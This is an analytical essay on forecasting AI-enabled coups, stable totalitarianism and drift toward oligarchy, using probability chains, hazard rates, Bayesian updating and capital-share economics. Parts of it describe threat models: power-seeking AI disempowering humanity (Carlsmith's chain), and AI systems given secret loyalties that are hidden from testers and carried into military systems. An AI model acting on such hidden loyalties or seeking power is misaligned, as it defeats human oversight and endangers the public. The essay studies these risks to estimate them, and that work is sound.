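An older version of the 80,000 Hours profile explains why the number of countries matters so much to Caplan. He thinks past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign armies defeated them or because a successor relaxed the system after the old leader died. News of better conditions in freer countries encouraged successors to do this. A single world state would have no foreign enemies, and its leaders would have no other country to compare it with.

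Caplan's conditional probabilities cover alternative scenarios rather than successive steps, but they still have to be consistent with his overall estimate of 5%. He puts the risk at 25% if a single world government emerges, so a 20% chance of such a government would account for the entire 5%. Caplan must therefore have thought world government no more than 20% likely. Someone who thought it 50% likely, and accepted the rest of his reasoning, would put the overall risk at 12.5% or more. None of his conditions involves AI, so his figures are little help in estimating how advanced AI would change the risk.

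Caplan did not take his 5% estimate very seriously. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated it and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The older 80,000 Hours profile puts the risk much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not last forever. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts a thousand years, so part of the disagreement is about which event to forecast.

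The current profile's chain, which covers roughly the next century, gives a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Multiplying these gives 0.3%. The steps closely resemble those of the coup model, but the result is about 33 times smaller, mostly because the last step is 5% instead of 40%. The last figure is lower because the regime has to do much more than seize one country. 80,000 Hours says it chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

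The most detailed chain concerns a different event, in which AI systems take power for themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would affect the world (65%).
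2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

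The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he left the six figures unchanged. Moderate increases in several premises can double the product. Raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46% brings it to 10%. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

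Neither the 5% nor the later figure belongs in a forecast of human power grabs, because Carlsmith explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI "empower[s] human actors in the wrong ways". His work is useful here mainly because he both uses the method and examines its weaknesses.

### Do long chains make everything look unlikely?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this way of reasoning tends to produce probabilities that are too low, a mistake he calls *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. With even odds at each stage, Trump would have had a 1.6% chance, but he won the nomination.

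Yudkowsky argues that these estimates go wrong partly because people judge each stage using only what they know now. Silver probably imagined Trump competing for delegates in the spring as Silver understood him at the time. He should have imagined that Trump had already won every earlier stage, and asked what those wins would have taught him about the candidate and the voters. Even people who know this in principle find it hard to adjust their beliefs enough for events that haven't happened. The coup model has the same weakness when it uses 0.4 instead of 0.625 as the probability of success.

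People are also reluctant to give any stage a high probability. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination in late March 2016. That required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read that events people call 90% certain happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who refuses to use such figures can make anything look nearly impossible by adding more stages.

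The last step of the coup model shows how this could happen. For a company, "the attempt succeeds" could be divided into four parts:

- The AI hides its loyalty from outside testers.
- Nobody uncovers the loyalty later.
- The loyalty carries over into military systems.
- The rest of the armed forces stand aside.

For the step to have a probability of 40%, each of its four parts needs a probability of about 80%. A cautious analyst who put 60% on each would get 13% for the step and 3.4% for the coup. But the fourth part matters only after the plotters have fooled every tester and gained control of weapons, so 60% may well be too low for it. Davidson believes one military system in ten on the plotters' side could be enough if the others were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

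Defenders of decomposition reply that the multiplication rule holds however long the chain is, so the product is right if the steps are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman quotes the objection in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and replies that his figures were conditional, though he had not made this clear enough.

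Carlsmith accepts that his six premises are open to these biases, but points out that a short argument has problems too. If an event really requires many things to happen, a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion may overlook some of them. He checked his answer by reducing the argument to three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a series of ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He considers this a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would take people who had seen neither version, and give the long one to some and the short one to others.

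The objection applies more strongly to Carlsmith's chain than to Davidson's, in which Davidson considers only two steps unlikely. Davidson also named his 10% figure first instead of multiplying to get it, so the greater risk is that he chose the steps to fit the figure.

### The routes a chain leaves out

Multiplying the steps in a chain gives the probability of one path to an outcome. If the outcome can also happen another way, the product is lower than the outcome's total probability, even when every number in the chain is right. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound for this reason. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, which would make his second premise false without preventing the catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but calls that adjustment "especially unprincipled".

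*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the missing part explicit by adding a separate term for permanent losses that occur without the catastrophe under study, including gradual disempowerment. An analyst may drop the term only by openly assuming that its probability is zero. The same idea applied to power concentration gives:

P(concentration) = P(coup) × P(concentration, given a coup) + P(concentration without a coup)

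The coup model covers only P(coup), and only for some coups. It leaves out coups by generals who act on their own and by foreign governments that hack a country's military AI. It also does not estimate the last term, which covers every way the owners of AI could become an oligarchy without seizing power.

The 80,000 Hours chain for stable totalitarianism may have a similar gap. Its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals. If "rivals" means other states, the chain omits a regime that entrenches itself permanently in one large country and leaves the others alone. But 80,000 Hours suggests in the same profile that control of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

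Adding routes can distort an estimate just as adding steps can. People find it hard to assign a probability as small as 0.1% to a scenario that someone has described vividly. Ten far-fetched routes at 3% each, treated as independent, combine to 26%, even if most of them are far less likely than 3%. Forecasters can partly correct for this by keeping the list short, adding a single category for everything else, and comparing the total with a direct estimate of the whole event. If the two disagree, they know to revise at least one of them.

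Some errors lie in the argument itself and would survive all of these corrections. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong, and the true probability has to allow for that:

P(event) = P(event, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(event, given a flawed one) × P(flawed)

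They developed the idea for very small risks and tested it on the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider. It matters less for Davidson's figure than for the much smaller one from 80,000 Hours. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being badly flawed, and that the risk would be 5% if it were flawed. The 10.4% from the coup model would fall only slightly, to 9.9%. The 0.3% for stable totalitarianism would rise to about 0.8%, and most of that 0.8% would come from the possibility that the calculation was wrong.

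## How does the probability change over time?

Davidson attached no deadline to the 10% he gave on AXRP, which makes it hard to set beside a five-year forecast. Analysts compare forecasts over different periods by converting them to a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance that the event happens within T years is:

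P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Running the formula backwards turns a published probability into a yearly rate.

### Two forecasts as yearly rates

In his interview for the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*), Davidson guessed that the probability for the United States was "10% or something" over the next 30 years. Based on existing political trends without AI, he would put it at perhaps 2%, about half the Laplace estimate for rich democracies. When the interviewer asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no figure.

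In the other forecast, Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation between late 2025 and late 2030 at 18%, or 11% with pragmatic measures against AI risks.

| Forecast | Published figure | Rate per year | Over 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, US coup, no AI | 2% in 30 years | 0.07% | 2% |
| Davidson, AI-enabled US coup | 10% in 30 years | 0.35% | 10% |
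| Saeri and colleagues, with measures | 11% in 5 years | 2.3% | 50% |
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | 18% in 5 years | 3.9% | 70% |

The panel's business-as-usual rate is eleven times Davidson's, and much of that gap is probably due to different definitions. Davidson's rate is for a coup in one country, while the panel's also covers worldwide inequality and large financial losses. The panel and Davidson may also disagree about the risk itself, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

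Nobody on the panel forecast a 70% risk over 30 years. Compounding the panel's 18% average to get that figure overstates the long-run risk, even if the yearly risk never changes, because the experts disagree. Suppose half of them thought the five-year risk was zero and the other half thought it was 36%. The average would be 18%, but over 30 years the first half's estimate would stay at zero and the second half's would reach 93%, for an average of 47%.

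### Why the yearly risk will rise and fall

AI-enabled coups depend on AI and robots that are still under development, so a constant hazard rate doesn't fit them. Davidson thinks secret loyalties more or less require AI that does most AI research, and many of his other scenarios require robots that can match human soldiers. He thinks weaker systems could still help with surveillance, or with a military coup that the president supports. The risk today is therefore above the no-AI baseline but probably well below its eventual peak.

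Davidson also expects the risk to fall again. He thinks it will probably appear and play out within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. If the whole 10% fell in four years, the rate during them would be 2.6% a year, more than seven times the constant rate in the table. The general formula allows for this by giving each year its own hazard:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

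How reassuring years without a coup should be depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant hazard, ten years without a coup would cut Davidson's 10% to 6.8% for the remaining twenty. But if dangerous AI systems had not arrived by then, those ten years would be very little evidence about what happens when they do.

By the same logic, he worries about the next five years only because AI research might speed itself up. Given that possibility, he cannot rule out automated AI research in three years, superintelligent systems under a few people's control in four, and a seizure of power a year later.

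### When might such AI arrive?

An analyst can separate the date of the technology from the danger it brings:

P(coup by 2040) = P(AI arrives by 2040) × P(coup, given that it arrives)

The earlier model with two independent routes gave a 19.7% chance of a coup. If that figure is conditional on very capable AI, a forecaster who gives such AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 gets 13.8%, and one who gives it a 30% chance gets 5.9%, even though both accept the 19.7%.

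The formula treats a coup as happening as soon as the AI arrives. If a coup usually took four years to unfold, the relevant number would be the chance that the AI arrives by 2036. The formula also leaves out coups that need only weaker AI.

Leaders in AI safety mostly expect AI that could automate nearly all jobs to arrive in the 2030s, so a 70% probability by 2040 would not be high among them. People who expect such AI soon are also more likely to choose to work in AI safety. Other groups give later dates, but they are often answering a different question.

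The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.)

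AI Impacts, a project that surveys published AI researchers, asks about two events. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", is when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. In the latest results, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024, the researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site.

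An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the answers were consistent, the date for all occupations would be no later than the date for every task, yet it is 56 years later. The previous survey had the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported 2047 for every task and 2116 for all occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the new survey are still unsure why the gap is so large.

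Applying the 19.7% to each forecast shows what the wording does to the result.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance of arrival | Implied chance of a coup by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical work | About 20% by 2039 | 3.9% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 | 7.9% |
| AI Impacts | Every task | 50% by 2042 | 9.9% |
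| AI Impacts | Every occupation | 50% by 2098 | 9.9% |

Ideally, an analyst would use a separate date for each route to a coup, because none of these events quite matches what a coup would require. A chief executive who wants to build secret loyalties into AI systems might need only AI that is superhuman at AI research, which could exist long before a machine can do every lawyer's or accountant's job. A president who wants to replace the infantry needs robots, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't cover.

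Some evidence suggests that the later dates are too late. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, more than seven months before that date. This is only one benchmark, and being too cautious about software tasks does not prove that the panel is wrong about everything else. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts probably undersamples researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences from which the project recruits. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of forecasters it reviews has moved its dates closer in recent years, and that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable.

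The danger may also depend on when very capable AI arrives. Arrival in 2029 would leave legislators little time to write rules for military robots, while arrival in 2060 might follow decades of practice at regulating them. If so, 19.7% is too low for early arrival and too high for late arrival, and a forecaster with short timelines should expect a larger difference than that between 13.8% and 5.9%.

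### A dangerous passage or a permanent condition?

Davidson expects the risk to fall after AI has spread through the economy, the government and the army. He thinks that if these AI systems obey the law and report attempts to seize power, a coup could become impossible unless most people wanted one. Society would then face the danger only once, during the transition. But every new president or chief executive brings new ambitions, and somebody has to keep the ability to change the AI's rules. A future leader might abuse that ability, so some risk could remain.

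Writing q for the transition risk and h for the continuing yearly risk gives:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)^T

Three forecasters could all estimate a 10% probability over 30 years and still give very different probabilities for the whole century, assuming that any transition takes place within the first 30 years.

| Kind of risk | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at the transition, nothing afterwards | 10% | 10% |
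| 5% at the transition, plus 0.18% a year | 10% | 21% |
| 0.35% a year throughout | 10% | 30% |

If the first forecaster is right, nearly all useful prevention has to happen before and during the transition. On the third view, a safeguard that works well for ten years and then lapses achieves much less than it would on the first.

Even if one country avoided an AI-enabled coup, the risk would remain elsewhere. Davidson imagines the United States remaining a democracy while China develops very powerful AI a few years later and its leader uses it to cement his control indefinitely. Davidson calls this outcome "a permanent loss for the world". If five countries each faced an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one coup would be 41%. The risks would hardly be independent, though. In another of Davidson's scenarios, a United States far ahead of everyone else uses secretly loyal AI to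 install its own representatives abroad.

### Outcomes that close off others

Unlike a coup, which can in principle be reversed, lock-in is permanent. Models represent it as an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. A simple model has three states: shared power, concentrated power that people can still undo, and lock-in.

By Przeworski and Limongi's figures, dictatorships became democracies at a rate of 2.06% a year. If a new AI-enabled dictatorship had that same chance of becoming a democracy each year, and a 1% chance each year of becoming locked in, it would end in lock-in 33% of the time, because 1 is about a third of 1 + 2.06. If AI halved the chance of becoming a democracy, the chance of lock-in would rise to 49%.

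According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who proposes a pathway to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction fail. In the three-state model, that explanation has to justify the two rates. Stead and Hobbs suggest some possible explanations. Rival countries and companies have often caused changes of leadership, but a self-reinforcing AI lead could put the leader beyond challenge. A society might also come to depend so heavily on the ruler's AI systems that it could not function without them.

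Absorbing states, which cannot be left once entered, can produce alarming results for purely mathematical reasons. If lock-in is the only absorbing state and the yearly chance of reaching it never falls to zero, the model is certain to reach lock-in eventually. Adding a second absorbing state of permanently secure democracy, like the one Davidson hopes for, removes that certainty. With a 0.35% yearly chance of lock-in and a 1% yearly chance of reaching security, the model ends in lock-in 26% of the time.

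AI takeover could also happen before a human coup. If AI systems have already taken power for themselves, no human group can use them to stage a coup, so the two are competing risks. Davidson gives each about 10%. If each would have a 10% chance over 30 years without the other, at a constant rate, the chance that a human coup happens first is 9.5%. A higher chance of AI takeover reduces this further, to 7.3% if AI takeover would have a 50% chance without the other risk.

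Better methods of keeping AI under control would make a human coup more likely, even if would-be plotters became no more capable, because a lower risk of AI takeover leaves more futures in which a coup could happen. By this arithmetic, if the risk of AI takeover fell from 50% to 10%, the chance of a coup would rise from 7.3% to 9.5%, though the total risk from both would still drop steeply. Some safeguards, such as audits that look for hidden goals of any kind, could lower both risks.

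Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey found a median probability of 10% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI. This figure cannot be used directly as the rival probability, because some respondents may have counted a permanent human dictatorship as disempowerment. If they did, subtracting the figure from the coup estimate would remove part of the event the analyst is trying to measure.

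### Simulating action and reaction

Hazard-rate models take political conditions as an outside input. Dynamic models are designed to generate those conditions by letting the current concentration of power affect later resistance. For example, *Polarization by Design* (2025) models how elites who can pay to shape public opinion behave as AI makes persuasion cheaper. In the model, a single elite benefits from increasing polarisation, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper. With two competing elites, the result can reverse. Each may then pull opinion towards consensus when it has the majority and towards division when it doesn't.

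Changing the model's structure from one elite to two can alter the direction of the result. A forecaster who modelled only one AI company, or treated all of them as a single bloc, could miss this effect. The model describes incentives under stated assumptions and does not estimate the probability of lock-in.

A made-up example shows what happens when a modeller does ask for dates. Let S be the share of economic power held by a few AI companies, starting at 10%. Left alone, the odds S/(1 − S) grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year. The public takes time to notice, and legislators take more time to act. Once a policy takes effect, it slows the growth rate by b, but the companies weaken it through lobbying in proportion to their share:

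growth rate of the odds = 0.20 − b × (1 − S)

With no policy, the companies reach 50% in year 11, 60% in year 13 and 80% in year 18. The date of the crisis therefore depends on which of these percentages the modeller chooses as the threshold, and the model gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The equation also has a tipping point. With b at 0.30, policy shrinks the companies' share if it takes effect while that share is below a third, but fails to stop its growth if it takes effect later. The companies pass a third after 7.5 years, so in the model that is the deadline for effective policy. But b is a guess, and the deadline moves to 4 years if b is 0.25 and to 11 years if b is 0.40. No one has measured how strongly future legislation will restrain AI companies precisely enough to choose between these values.

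Putting a range on the guess for b does not solve the problem, because the resulting probability comes almost entirely from the range chosen rather than from evidence about society. For example, if policy takes effect after eight years and b is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40, the chance that policy comes too late is 55%. The model is better evidence for a narrower claim, that delay can matter a great deal if lobbying grows with market power. Even this claim depends on leaving out rivals, elections and anything else that might break up the companies' share.

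### Updating on the Anthropic dispute

Forecasters also have to revise their estimates as events happen. They can do this with Bayes' rule, by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, a 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false changes the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

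Stead and Hobbs call a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War "a warning shot" for how these risks will materialise. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the dispute began because the department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which let it bar Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

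Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that an American president will carry out an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, and then the government clashes with an AI company over limits on military work. They might think such a clash 40% likely in futures that contain a coup and 20% likely in the others. The ratio of 2 raises their estimate to about 18%. The 20% deserves as much thought as the 40%, because governments often fight with suppliers over terms, and many officials who have no intention of undermining democracy would object to a company's limits on military work. If the clash was just as likely without a future coup, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

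The court rulings that followed were mixed evidence. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge found the designation to be unlawful retaliation against Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable security concern, not proof that Anthropic had a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

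Suppose the California ruling was 0.6 times as likely in a future with a coup as in one without, since it shows a court restraining the executive, and the appeals ruling was 1.3 times as likely. The estimate then falls from 18% to 12% and rises to 15%. These ratios are illustrative, and the 1.3 may well be too high. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the rulings concern different statutes and that the appeals court distinguished the California reasoning instead of rejecting it. The appeals decision may therefore be better evidence of how one procurement law is worded than of how judges would treat a president seizing power.

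The same events could lower the risk of a coup by a company. A leading AI developer seems less likely to overpower a government that can force it out of the government's supply chain, and a company with no access to military systems has fewer chances to plant secret loyalties in them. An estimate of the combined risk of a coup by a company or the president should therefore change less than an estimate for the president alone.

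Forecasters also risk double counting. Davidson's 10% already reflected his view that the United States was doing a poor job of constraining the executive. Someone who starts from his figure and then treats the department's conduct as a complete surprise counts part of that view twice. The two rulings arose from the same facts, so a forecaster should judge the second in light of the first.

The case was still open in November 2026. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

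A forecaster can decide now how much each result would change their estimate. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so anyone who would raise their estimate after either result should raise it now. If someone's estimate is 15%, and they give Anthropic a 75% chance of winning and would drop to 14% if it did, they must go up to 18% if it loses.

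## Can economic models put numbers on a slow drift towards oligarchy?

The chains for an AI-enabled coup leave out gradual oligarchy, which begins with a shift of income from workers to the owners of capital. Economic models offer a way to estimate that shift. Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as machines, buildings and software. Most adults can sell their labour, but a minority owns most of the capital. So if AI and robots take over work that people now do, incomes should become more unequal, and the richest owners might gain enough influence to govern everyone else.

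### How income divides between workers and owners

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. In the simplest models σ never changes, and capital and labour each earn what an extra unit of them adds to output. Then:

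capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^ρ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K/L is capital per worker, and c is a constant that depends on the technology. The exponent combines two opposing effects. As K/L rises, owners have more machines to rent out, but each machine earns less relative to a worker. The first effect is stronger when σ is above 1, so capital's share of income rises. The share falls when σ is below 1 and stays constant when σ is exactly 1, because the two effects cancel out.

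Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 1.5, ρ is 1/3 and the ratio rises 2.15-fold, to 1.44, which gives capital 59% of income. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ratio falls to 0.37, which gives capital 27% of income.

| σ | Capital share after a tenfold rise | After a thousandfold rise | Wages after the tenfold rise |
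|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 11% | 2.6 times higher |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 2.5 times higher |
| 1.5 | 59% | 87% | 2.1 times higher |
| 3 | 76% | 99% | 1.6 times higher |

Wages rise in every row, so workers in this model can become richer even as their share of income falls. But the model may overstate how well workers do, because it holds c fixed. Automation can raise c by shifting whole tasks from workers to machines. This can increase the capital share even when σ is below 1, and it can also lower wages.

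The drift could be very slow. With σ at 1.5, capital per worker would have to grow about 2,500-fold before owners received 90% of income. That would take roughly 260 years at 3% annual growth, but only 30 years at 30%.

### Past evidence and future machines

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that AI will push σ above 1. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. His argument requires σ to have been above 1 for centuries, which Trammell and Patel think is false.

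A good deal of evidence supports them. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Studies of firms and industries show that returns fall quickly as capital accumulates. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also concentrate on saving labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disagrees with much of the essay but accepts that most estimates put σ well below 1.

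All these estimates come from economies where people had to run the machines. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, but a robot that can operate other robots doesn't face that limit. Trammell and Patel's case for a higher σ is therefore based on what full automation means, and data on past machines can't confirm or refute it. If AI leaves even a few important jobs that only humans can do, demand for those workers could raise labour's share instead.

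It may be possible to see the change coming. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself.

### What economists expect

Forecasters can also estimate the outcomes directly, without using σ. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents made forecasts for the United States, both overall and under three scenarios defined by what AI can do by 2030.

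In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced human a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050, except for growth, which is forecast for 2045 to 2049.

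| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

Economists expect the rapid scenario to make the United States more unequal than at any time since the late 1930s. They attribute the loss of about 10 million jobs to AI, roughly half of the fall in labour force participation. But they expect the median household's real income to reach $100,000, compared with $93,175 in their overall forecast. Superforecasters expect rapid progress to concentrate wealth only slightly more, with the top tenth holding 75% instead of 74.5%.

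The forecasts for labour's share are hard to reconcile with σ staying at 0.8 and nothing else changing. If σ is 1.5 and all income outside labour's share counts as capital income, capital per worker would have to grow about 3.5-fold for labour's share to fall from 55.5% to 45%. If σ is below 1, only a change in technology that favours capital could produce that fall.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service jobs to grow to 57% of the labour force by 2050, which implies that people remain necessary for a lot of work. Trammell and Patel's essay assumes machines that can do everything, which explains some of the difference between the two forecasts.

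The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues divided the variation in economists' forecasts of wealth inequality in 2050 into its sources. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty within a given scenario, and 19% from disagreement about what that scenario would do to the economy. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounted for only 0.1%. The 19% may be too high if economists interpreted "rapid" differently. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards the past.

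The ownership figures make it possible to estimate what a change in the capital share does to personal incomes. Suppose the richest tenth of households own 71% of the capital and earn 30% of the wages (the second figure is a guess). If capital receives 40% of income, they get:

0.40 × 0.71 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.46

The top tenth get 54% of national income at a capital share of 59%, and 41% at a capital share of 27%. A tenfold increase in capital per worker with σ at 1.5 gives them another 8% of national income. That is a large shift, but far short of a few people owning everything.

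### Does inequality ever stop growing?

Trammell and Patel reach a more extreme result by letting the capital share approach 100% and looking at which capital people own. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared, above the highest national income figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. It could rise further because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which are of little use in an automated economy. The coefficient for shares in public companies is above 0.9, and ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated.

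Inequality would then level off if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, partly because fast-growing companies increasingly stay private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Small differences in returns compound slowly. If a group starts with 30% of all wealth and its wealth grows at 12% a year while everyone else's grows at 10%, it would own half after 47 years and 90% after about 170.

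Albrecht's main objection is that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. If labour keeps any value, the share can approach 100% only if capital accumulates forever, and people will keep investing only while the return covers their impatience and the machines' loss in value. He suggests that rapid progress could make AI hardware lose 30% of its value each year, because next year's chips would be much better. If impatience adds 3%, the return would have to stay above 33% permanently. Otherwise accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

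Forethought's Tom Davidson estimates that robots and factories could double about once a year after AI matches humans. That would easily clear a 33% hurdle at first, but it doesn't show that returns would stay that high forever. The dispute about the endpoint matters less for forecasting oligarchy than for economic theory. Owners could dominate politics with 70% of national income, so a forecaster looking at the next 50 years doesn't need to know whether their share eventually reaches 100%.

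Other critics doubt that property rights would survive at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the essay's assumptions, but some of those are unstated: that humans remain the main owners of capital, control what their AI systems do with it, and can rely on the law to protect unlimited fortunes. Ben Thompson, responding to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd that such capable AI would remain under human control and subject to today's property laws. If AI systems ended up owning everything, the result would be an AI takeover, so an estimate of the probability of human oligarchy has to include the probability that human property rights survive.

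### Can one country outgrow the rest?

The same arithmetic applies between countries. Poor countries have grown quickly since the mid-twentieth century by giving underused workers better equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end when production no longer needs workers.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, asks whether the leader could go further and produce nearly all of the world's output. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if output can buy more AI and robots, and those produce more output, growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula:

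Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k sets the speed. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and 3% annual growth, and another starts with 40% and 2% growth, the larger bloc's share rises to 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 93% after 32. Its output becomes infinite shortly after year 33, so the formula can describe an acceleration only until physical limits intervene.

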